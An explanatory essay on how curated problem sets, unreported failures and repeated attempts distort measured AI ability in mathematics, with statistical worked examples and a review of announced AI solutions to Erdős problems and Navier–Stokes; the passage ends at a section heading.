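# How hand-picked problem sets can mislead about AI capability

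## What a test score says, and about which tasks

In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it released nothing on roughly nine in ten. A reader who hears only the first number won't know this and will picture a system that solves research problems by the hundred.

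An AI system's measured ability depends on which problems its testers choose and which results they report. This is true of any test, but it matters more for AI than for most subjects because AI systems are often strong on one kind of task and weak on another that looks much the same to people. Testers will overstate what a system can do if they pick problems that suit it, and understate it if they hunt for failures. OpenAI's numbers could be used to do either. The model produced a result on about nine per cent of the problems, which would be a poor mark in a school exam, but nobody had solved these problems before.

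Most claims about AI ability rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), an analysis of how people build and use such tests, points out that companies quote benchmark scores in press releases and regulatory filings, and that the public uses them to rank competing systems. It therefore helps to be exact about what a score covers.

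### Populations, lists and samples

The *task population* is the whole range of tasks that a claim about ability covers. For the claim "AI can solve open problems in mathematics", the population is every unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody has a list of those, so a tester has to draw problems from a narrower list, called the *sampling frame*. One such list holds the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician. It is convenient, but it reflects his own interests. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built a benchmark on these problems and warned readers against treating it as a sample from all fields of mathematics.

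A *random sample* is a set of problems drawn by chance, each with a known probability of being chosen. If a tester numbers 1,000 problems and draws 100 by lottery, each problem has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen. The system's success rate on those 100 is a fair estimate of its rate on the 1,000, but not of its rate on problems outside the list.

A *curated set* consists of problems that someone chose by judgement rather than at random. Nearly all benchmarks are curated. Esposito and Zhang note that designers typically look for questions that span a range of difficulty, have a clear answer and are easy to mark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, describes a small curated set of 14 unsolved problems. Professional mathematicians proposed the problems from their own research and rated how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI wrote that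 it would ideally have taken a random sample of all unsolved problems. It settled for problems where a computer program can check a proposed solution, so the set leans toward combinatorics and number theory, and toward concrete requests such as finding a polynomial with a given property.

That leaning could produce a *selection effect*, a difference between a result and the truth about the whole population that comes from how the cases were chosen. If AI systems are better at problems with checkable answers than at the rest of mathematics, their success rate on Epoch AI's set will exceed their rate on open problems in general, even if the marking is perfect. Epoch AI raised this possibility when it published the set, before any system had solved a problem in it. Selection could also make the success rate on the set lower than the general rate. At least two mathematicians had seriously attempted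 each problem, and in some cases 50 or more had, so these problems may well be harder than the ordinary open problem that nobody has found time for.

*Reporting bias* is the tendency to announce successes and leave out failures. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems and gave the cost of each. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, remarked that there was no word on how many other problems OpenAI had spent the same amount on without solving. The missing figure is the *denominator*, the number of problems attempted, which a reader can compare with the number solved. For the October release the denominator is about 4,000, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* directs readers to statistics on the attempted problems. A published result can suffer from both a selection effect, which can enter before the test begins,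 and reporting bias, which can enter after it ends.

Two more terms, *contamination* and *Lean*, come up whenever AI systems do mathematics. Contamination is the presence of a problem's solution, or much of it, in the model's training data, so that a correct answer may come from memory. To limit it, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its questions out of developers' reach, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports, and Epoch AI can drop any Erdős problem that someone solved before a model's training data ends. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. A proof that passes is correct, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original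 problem. Lean also can't supply a missing denominator, because a collection of correct proofs doesn't show how many attempts failed.

### Three questions a result may answer

One correct solution is enough to show that an AI system can solve a problem. This holds even if the developer tried a thousand problems and published only the one success, provided that the solution is correct and did not come from the training data. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof", citing the unit distance problem as an example. That problem asks how many pairs of points in a set of a given size in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

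A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. When Epoch AI first typed its open problems into two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers but showed little promise on the real ones. Sometimes they recognised a problem as unsolved and gave up. Epoch AI took this as a reason to try again with more computing time and better tools. Some of the problems may also have no solution, since Epoch AI aimed only for problems that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated.

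Estimating how often a system solves a kind of problem requires a denominator and a list of problems with some known relation to the population. Epoch AI offers its open problems as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI in mathematics, a stable set against which to count future successes. This is better than counting announcements, but the set is curated, so a success rate on it applies only to those problems. Extending that rate to mathematics at large requires a further argument.

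NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes two measures that people confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always less certain, because the benchmark could have contained other questions. One model can therefore clearly beat another on a benchmark even when the evidence doesn't establish which is better at that kind of question.

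An overall success rate does not show which tasks a system fails. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two of the tasks, word problems about small tables of data and judgements on whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied more from question to question but were more consistent when a model was asked the same question again. The logic problems were more alike in difficulty, and a model was more likely to get the same one right on one attempt and wrong on another. Users benefit from finding out which questions a model fails consistently, while asking several times may help when its failures vary between attempts.

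People arguing about AI often confuse whether a system can do something at all with how often it does it. Solving a famous problem shows that a system can solve such a problem, but enthusiasts treat it as evidence of how often the system would succeed. Sceptics make the same mistake when they see a silly error and conclude that the system lacks the ability altogether, when the error shows only that it sometimes fails.

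### The jagged frontier

People have long suspected that different tasks are hard for machines than for humans. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily be made to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. The idea that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox.

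Moravec's paradox holds that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested this claim and that it may be a selection effect. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting and leave them out. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. If researchers discard 90 of the tasks that are easy for both and 90 of those that are hard for both, 110 tasks that are hard for people remain, and 100 of them (91%) are easy for machines. Of the 110 remaining tasks that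 are easy for people, only 10 are easy for machines. The selection alone creates a strong inverse relation. Narayanan has not shown that the paradox arose this way, which would require a random sample of tasks that nobody has drawn. But his argument removes most of the support that familiar examples seem to give the paradox.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) is a working paper on an experiment with management consultants who used the language model GPT-4. It suggested that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily while others that seem about as difficult are beyond its abilities. Its examples were coming up with ideas, which was unexpectedly easy for language models at the time, and basic arithmetic, which was unexpectedly hard for some of them. A single piece of work can include tasks on both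 sides of the frontier, and the frontier moves as models improve.

In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", the odd fact that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list (O'Toole, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that the earlier phrase might have been at the back of his mind.

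Models have improved a great deal since then, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got both wrong, at a time when AI was contributing machine-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

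The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly at a single try. The exam groups its prompts into families of four close variants, and these five models succeeded at least once in every family. They succeeded all four times in 85.8% of families on average. Some of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance on each of four tries would get all four right only 89% of the time. Still, the top models are less consistent on these easy tasks than people would expect. Weaker models were far less consistent, and across all 18 models the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly for "shock value", meaning how surprising it would be for a leading model to fail, so the error rate is not an estimate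 for easy tasks in general.

### Why uneven ability makes the choice of problems matter

Because the frontier of AI ability is jagged, a tester can't tell which tasks a system can do from how hard they are for people. If ability fell smoothly as tasks got harder for people, the tester could find the point where the system begins to fail and infer that it can do everything easier. A few hard problems would be enough, since a system that could prove a new theorem could also count coffee mugs. Difficulty for people would be almost as useful a guide under a strict version of Moravec's paradox, in which the tasks hardest for people are the easiest for AI.

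Exams for people depend on skill at one task predicting skill at similar ones. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that this often holds for people but not for AI. An examiner can ask a law student about a handful of cases and form a reasonable view of the student's grasp of many others. Correct answers from a model on the same cases are weaker evidence about the rest.

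If a system gets 95% of algebra problems right and 35% of problems about diagrams, its true success rate on a task population with equal parts of each is 65%. On average, it would score 89% on a test with nine algebra problems for every diagram problem, and 41% on a test with the proportions reversed. The scores would differ this much even if nobody cheated, every answer was marked correctly, and both testers published everything. If the system had a 65% success rate on each kind of problem, the mixture would not affect its average score.

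In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans applies the same reasoning to organisations that buy AI systems. Each buyer has a different mixture of tasks from the one a benchmark scores. According to Gans, a system will do worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation relies most on the tasks the system handles worst. If the organisation relies most on the tasks the system handles best, the system will do better in use than on the benchmark.

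Including easy, medium and hard questions in fair proportion may not be enough to stop a test score from misleading, judging by NIST's analysis of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond. This benchmark consists of difficult science questions whose writers labelled each one for difficulty, from hard undergraduate level up to expert. The typical question was about equally hard for the models whatever its label. NIST cautions that the writers may have misjudged how hard the questions are even for people, so this is not conclusive evidence of a jagged frontier. Difficulty for the models varied more by subject, with chemistry harder than physics or biology. Gans recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can weight the figures to match its own work. For GPQA-Diamond, at least, a breakdown by subject would be more useful for this purpose than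 one by labelled difficulty.

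## The statistics of choosing problems

A short formula gives the size of the error that results when a tester chooses problems by judgement. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have neglected 700 of them and studied 250, and the other 50 are famous. An AI model gets one attempt at each, with a 12% chance of solving a neglected problem, a 4% chance for a studied one and a 2% chance for a famous one. These chances are not estimates for any real model. On average, the model will solve 84 neglected problems, 10 studied ones and 1 famous one, for a total of 95, or 9.5%.

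A mathematician now picks all 50 famous problems and 18 of the studied ones as a 68-problem test. The model will solve 1.72 of these on average, or about 2.5%. Both percentages correctly describe the same model, but they are 7 points apart.

### The covariance formula

Let p(x) be the chance that the model solves problem x in one attempt. Let π(x) be problem x's share of the task population (1/1,000 for every problem here), and let q(x) be its share of the chosen set. The ratio w(x) = q(x)/π(x) measures how heavily the chooser favoured the problem. A problem with w = 1 has the same share of the chosen set as of the population, one with w = 2 has twice that share, and one with w = 0 was left out.

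The average success rate on the chosen set is the sum of q(x)p(x) over all the problems. Since q = πw, this is also the sum of π(x)w(x)p(x), which is the population average of w times p. The population average of w alone is 1, because it is the sum of q(x), and the shares of the chosen set add up to 1. Subtracting the population's success rate therefore gives

average of p under q − average of p under π = average of wp − (average of w) × (average of p) = Cov(w, p)

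where every average after the first equals sign is over the population. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if the chooser tended to favour problems on which the model does well, and the test then overstates the model's success rate. It is negative if the chooser tended to favour problems on which the model does badly.

To check the formula on the invented list, we multiply each group's share of the population by w − 1 and by the difference between the group's success rate and 9.5%.

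| Group | Share of population | Chance of success | w | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | 70% | 12% | 0 | −1.75 points |
| Studied | 25% | 4% | 1.06 | −0.08 points |
| Famous | 5% | 2% | 14.71 | −5.14 points |
| All | 100% | 9.5% | 1 (average) | −6.97 points |

The contributions add up to the 7-point gap. Most of the gap comes from the famous problems, which are overrepresented in the test by a factor of nearly 15.

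An odd-looking set can still give an accurate score if the choice of problems is unrelated to the model's chances of solving them. A second model that solves 5% of problems in every group would score 5% on the mathematician's set, the same as on the whole list. It would also beat the first model, which scores 2.5% on that set, although the first model solves nearly twice as many problems on the whole list (95 against 50). Giving every model the same questions is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, unless the comparison is only about those questions.

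### Why a larger set does not cure the bias

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, derived a version of this formula for surveys in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). Let f be the fraction of the population that ends up in the sample. If every sampled item counts equally, then w is 1/f for items in the sample and 0 for the rest, and the covariance splits into three factors:

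sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between an item's value and whether it got into the sample. Meng calls this the data defect correlation. The middle factor depends only on how much of the population the sample covers, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, which reflects how much the items differ. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, however it was collected.

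In the invented example, f is 0.068, which makes the middle factor 3.70. The chances of success have a standard deviation of 3.84 points, and ρ is −0.49, so the product is again about −7 points. A real tester sees only whether the model solved each problem, and those results vary mostly because of luck, so the correlation between being in the test and being solved is only about −0.06 on average. Most researchers would call that negligible, but it corresponds to the same 7-point gap.

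Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around one divided by the square root of the population size. When people choose the items, or the items are self-selected, nothing keeps ρ that small. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election, meaning they were very slightly less likely than others to be in the sample and report their preference. With a ρ of that size, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, is no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

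The mathematician's 68 problems give an estimate of the success rate on the whole list that is about as accurate as one from 16 random problems. Suppose the list had 10,000 problems in the same proportions, and the mathematician chose 680 in the same way. The gap would still be 7 points, and the estimate would be less accurate than one from 18 random problems. The extra problems reduce the error from luck, which was already the smaller part of the error. They also narrow the usual margin of error, so the wrong answer looks more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

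The paradox appeared in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys from the first half of 2021 with official counts of first doses. One survey recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. In May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and at its worst it was no more accurate than a random sample of about 10 people. Another survey, with about 1,000 responses per round from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, was much more accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

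*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, objects that the identity leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey tracks trends well. Meng also says that the identity applies only where the recorded answers can be trusted. In an AI test, the equivalent requirement is correct marking. If a grader accepts wrong proofs, the score will be wrong even if the problems were chosen at random.

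Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the paradox on data about AI. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated language models' responses from 1 to 100 and chose which response to continue with. All 68,371 responses have ratings, so the true averages are known. People gave an average of 81.7 to the responses they chose and 54.1 to the others. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a rejected response was about twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, much as complaints bring bad conversations to a company's attention. The correlation between being sampled and the rating had a magnitude of only about 0.03, but the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

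Adding an AI judge's predictions for all the responses does not solve this problem, because the standard method corrects the judge using its errors on the responses that people rated, and those come from the same skewed sample. In PRISM, the judge also missed most of the difference that drove the selection. It scored chosen and rejected responses about 5 points apart, while users rated them about 28 points apart.

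A larger sample helps once it covers most of the population, since the middle factor of the identity falls to zero when f reaches 1. The improvement can be slow. If the mathematician adds problems in order of fame, a test of 300 problems will include all the famous and studied ones, but the model's average score will be 3.7%, still almost 6 points too low. The score will be 7% at 500 problems and will reach the correct 9.5% only at 1,000. Meng thinks a self-reported dataset covering 80% of US voters would probably be more trustworthy than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, but is no longer confident of that at 50% coverage.

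Weighting is another possible remedy. If the tester knows each problem's chance of entering the test, they can weight each result by one divided by that chance, so that a problem from an under-represented group counts for more. This would restore the balance between the mathematician's famous and studied problems and raise the estimate from 2.5% to 3.7%. It could not correct for the neglected problems, because none are in the set. Meng adds that very uneven weights can increase the error, and that weighting is unlikely to bring ρ down to the level of a random sample when the chances are guesses.

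A tester can't measure ρ from the chosen problems alone, because that requires information about the problems that were left out. The true averages for vaccination and for PRISM came from outside the samples. For open problems in mathematics, someone would have to run the model on the problems the curator rejected.

### Which way each selection rule pushes the score

Reporting only successes raises the apparent success rate to 100%. If the developer of the invented model announces its 95 solutions and none of its failures, the apparent rate is 90.5 percentage points too high. If the developer also announced one in ten of the failures, the apparent rate would be 51%, still far above the true rate of 9.5%.

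The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that much of the public evidence on AI in mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias. Developers often also omit the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. Tao described the record in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Quanta Magazine adds that the successes are still notable, and reporting bias does not affect whether a proof is correct.

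Choosing problems that look solvable usually raises the score too. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". A tester who looked only for such problems, taking all 68 from the neglected group, would find a success rate of 12% on average, 2.5 points above the true rate. This error is much smaller than the one from choosing famous problems, because the neglected group already makes up most of the list.

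The same thing can happen unintentionally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, gives the example of questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on them would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models struggled with, according to the review. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 27% used convenience sampling, which means taking questions that were already available, and only 17.1% used random sampling or a related method.

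Choosing problems by how hard they are for people can raise or lower a model's score. It lowered the invented model's score because that model, like mathematicians, does worse on the famous problems. But a model might do unusually well on famous problems, for instance because people have written so much about them that the training data contains most of the ideas it needs. Suppose the chance of solving a famous problem were 20% instead of 2%, with the other chances unchanged. The mathematician's set, which looks like the hardest test, would then give an average score of 15.8%, more than 5 points above the true rate of 10.4% on the whole list. Since AI models can fail at problems people find easy and solve ones people find hard, a tester who knows only that a set is hard for people can't tell whether it will overstate or understate a model's ability.

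### Retesting what a model has just failed

A tester can also collect the problems that a model has just failed, so the model's score on this set starts at zero. If the same model tries them again, its score will probably rise even though the model has not changed. This effect is called regression to the mean. Results chosen for being unusually bad or good are partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next attempt.

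On the invented list, the model leaves 905 problems unsolved on average in the first round: 616 neglected, 240 studied and 49 famous. If the chances stay the same and each attempt is independent of the last, the model will solve about 74 of the neglected problems, 10 of the studied ones and 1 of the famous ones in a second round. Its score on these 905 problems will rise from 0% to 9.3%. The developer might credit a new prompt or an update for this, but the model would have done just as well without it. On the 95 problems that the model solved in the first round, its score would fall from 100% to about 11%.

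The rebound is larger on easy tasks. A model with a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 easy questions correctly will get about 100 wrong. Someone could publish those 100 real failures as a list of things the model can't do, but the list would understate the model's ability, because it would get about 90 of them right on a second try.

How far the score rebounds depends on how much of the failure was luck. NIST's analysis of BIG-Bench Hard found that models were more consistent on repeated attempts at some kinds of question than at others. If a model always fails the same 905 problems, it will score zero on them again. Only fresh attempts can distinguish consistent failure from bad luck. Comparisons between models are also affected, because a new model that is no better than the old one can still score above zero on the old one's failures. Adversarially filtered benchmarks keep only questions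 that certain models got wrong, which puts those models at the same disadvantage.

Some testers try to save money by using other models' answers to pick a small subset of questions from which they can predict the score on a full benchmark. According to Kawano and colleagues, a study of these methods found that none consistently predicted the full score better than the average score on a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models behind the predictions, as is usually the case when a developer tests its latest model.

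### Many attempts

A low success rate still produces many successes if there are enough attempts. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will solve about 100 if someone runs it on 100,000 problems. Readers who see 100 solutions may think the model is reliable, though it fails 99.9% of the time. This best-of-many problem is worse when the failures go unreported.

A model may also try the same problem several times. If each try independently has chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 2% and k = 10, this is 18%. With ten tries at every problem on the invented list, the model would solve about 505 neglected problems, 84 studied ones and 9 famous ones at least once. That is 598 out of 1,000, compared with 95 for a single try. The success rate per attempt is 9.5% in both cases.

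This calculation depends on what the 12% means. The model might have a 12% chance of solving each neglected problem, or it might solve 84 of them every time and the other 616 never. If the other groups were also split this way, ten tries would solve the same 95 problems as one. A single round of attempts can't distinguish a model that could solve 598 problems in ten tries from one that would still solve only 95, because both get the same score on average.

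For a mathematician who wants solutions, the number of problems solved at least once in many tries may be the more useful figure. If Lean can check each proof cheaply, nine failures before a success cost money but don't mislead anyone. In medicine or law there is often no such check, and a user with ten different answers still has to work out which one is right. Reports that count problems solved at least once should therefore also give the number of tries, and preferably the cost.

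Testers can also run a whole test many times and report only the best run. The invented model solves 1.72 of the mathematician's 68 problems on average. If a developer runs the test 20 times, there is about an 86% chance that at least one run will solve four or more. That run would score 5.9% or higher, more than double the model's average on the set. In this case, the curated set understates the model's rate on the full list, while reporting the best run overstates its rate on the set. The two errors partly cancel, but readers couldn't know that from the published score.

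### What one success, two successes or none can establish

A correct solution that did not come from the training data proves only that the model's chance of solving that problem is above zero. If the model solved the problem in its only attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for its chance of solving it again runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, the interval lies entirely below 0.6%. Readers can't calculate an interval when the developer doesn't disclose the number of attempts. The solution also doesn't establish the model's chance of solving any other problem, even one that looks similar.

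When the number of problems attempted is known, a tester can at least measure the uncertainty that comes from luck. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 curated open problems. The best model solved 2 (2.9%) and the others solved none. Clopper and Pearson's exact method (1934) gives a range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the best model's result. The lower limit, about 0.4%, is the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of solving two or more. The upper limit, about 10%, is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of solving two or fewer.

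The textbook shortcut treats the score as if it followed a bell curve. Here it gives an interval from −1.1% to 7%, although no success rate can be negative. The interval also shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%. If a model gets every question wrong, the interval has zero width, as if the model were certain to fail every future question. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

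When a model fails all n problems, the rule of three is an easy substitute for the exact method used above. It puts the upper 95% limit on the model's success rate at about 3/n. A model with success rate p fails n independent problems with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 68 failures the limit is 4.4%. The exact two-sided method would give 5.3%, because the rule leaves all of the 5% on one side. A score of zero on 68 problems is thus compatible with a model that solves one such problem in 25.

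Small counts are also weak evidence that one model is better than another. If two equally able models solve two problems between them, and each model is equally likely to be the one that solves each problem, a given model has a one-in-four chance of solving both, so a score of 2 to 0 could easily be luck. The score still shows that the higher-scoring model can solve those two problems, which may matter more than the comparison if the problems are important.

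### Why the interval does not reach the population

All these intervals rest on the assumption that the problems behave like independent random draws from the population of interest. The calculation uses only the numbers of successes and attempts, so it can't account for how the problems were chosen. It would give the same limits of 0.4% and 10% for 68 problems drawn at random, 68 famous problems or 68 that the developer had picked to suit the model.

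For a curated set, a confidence interval might describe the larger collection of problems that the same curator would have chosen. This requires the curator's taste to stay the same and the problems to be fairly independent, and they may not be independent, since one new idea could solve several related problems at once. Generalizing beyond that collection requires knowing the covariance between whether a problem is chosen and the model's chance of solving it, which can't be determined from the results on the set.

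The invented list shows how little a tester can conclude without that knowledge. Suppose a tester knew the model's exact success rates on famous and studied problems, 2% and 4%, but had never tested it on a neglected one. The model would solve 11 of the famous and studied problems on average, and could solve anywhere from none to all of the 700 neglected ones. Its success rate on the whole list could therefore be anywhere between 1.1% and 71.1%, and more tests on famous and studied problems would not narrow that range.

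If the invented model solved 2 of the mathematician's 68 problems, the exact interval would just include the true population rate of 9.5%, but only because the sample is small. With 17 successes in 680 problems chosen the same way from the longer list, the interval would run from about 1.5% to 4%, well below the true rate. A random sample of 68 from the original list would typically contain six or seven problems that the model solves. Six successes would give an interval from about 3% to 18%, which is wider than the curated set's interval but applies to all 1,000 problems.

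## Announced solutions of famous problems

An announcement that AI has solved a famous problem is the same kind of evidence as a medical case report, which describes a single patient. A case report can establish that a treatment once worked, but not how often it works, because the doctor usually picked the patient for an unusual outcome. To judge how much an AI success shows, a reader needs to know how the solvers came to work on that problem, what it cost and what else they tried. The announcements between October 2025 and November 2026 differed widely in how much of this they disclosed.

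### Erdős problems and forgotten papers

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the problems of Paul Erdős. The more than a thousand problems range from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* An "open" listing on the site roughly means that a mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

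In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems with this label. The model had found them in existing papers. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* calls an OpenAI claim of this sort technically true, since the model did find a solution, but it had not developed a new proof. Finding forgotten papers helps mathematicians, but it takes skill at searching, which is a different ability from proving something new.

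That December Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, a college dropout, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They learned to present problems to the model as easier than they were, because it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. It was the second time Barreto had made this mistake, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, and he asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

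On 4 January 2026 the pair obtained a proof of Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. But when a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems the site listed as open that month, it found nine forgotten solutions and only four new ones.

### From the unit distance problem to OpenAI's ten results

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and mathematicians generally agreed. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than he thought possible by using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. In a companion paper, nine mathematicians assessed the work. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would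 have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Quanta Magazine reports that within days, related techniques had led to solutions of other important problems.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. He credited the discovery to Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The determinant measures how the map changes volumes. The counterexample is explicit, so anyone with algebra software can check it without knowing how he and Claude found it.

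OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists them. One settles Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, and others resolve Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183.

In all three cases, the model's developer or one of its employees decided what to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom cite these announcements as impressive demonstrations, but note that the solvers had not published the prompts and interactions behind them, so outsiders can't tell how much human insight guided the search. OpenAI gave a cost for each of its August results, but not the number of failures.

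That same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when a staff member asked it to, but had found a related result along the way. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. This is better disclosure than usual, although Anthropic reported the failure alongside a success. Companies have much less reason to mention failed attempts that yield nothing publishable.

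### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Six were still open when OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved one, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly and obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

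In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI explained how it came to work on the problem. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They assigned a new internal model to all the open Millennium problems, a few other important problems and a set of easier ones. Many copies of the model, called agents, worked at once and could run code, consult a stored version of the internet and exchange messages. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids without viscosity, which obey the Euler equations. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the effort began.

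OpenAI took agents off the other five problems once Navier–Stokes looked most promising. Those five never got a comparable attempt, so it would be wrong to call this a success rate of one in six.

The agents also had several ways to succeed. The official problem has four versions, two that call for a proof that the fluid stays smooth and two that call for a disproof, and OpenAI gave the proof and disproof versions to separate groups. The successful result was a disproof with an outside force acting on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on the Euler equations with such a force. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning of their work. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour related to the pair, but writes that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release.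 In November, Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

Whoever is right about the details, a rumour that a problem has been solved strongly suggests that it can be solved. A laboratory that follows such rumours will succeed more often than one that chooses problems at random. Terence Tao, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort on a problem, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions as a result.

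### The Riemann hypothesis

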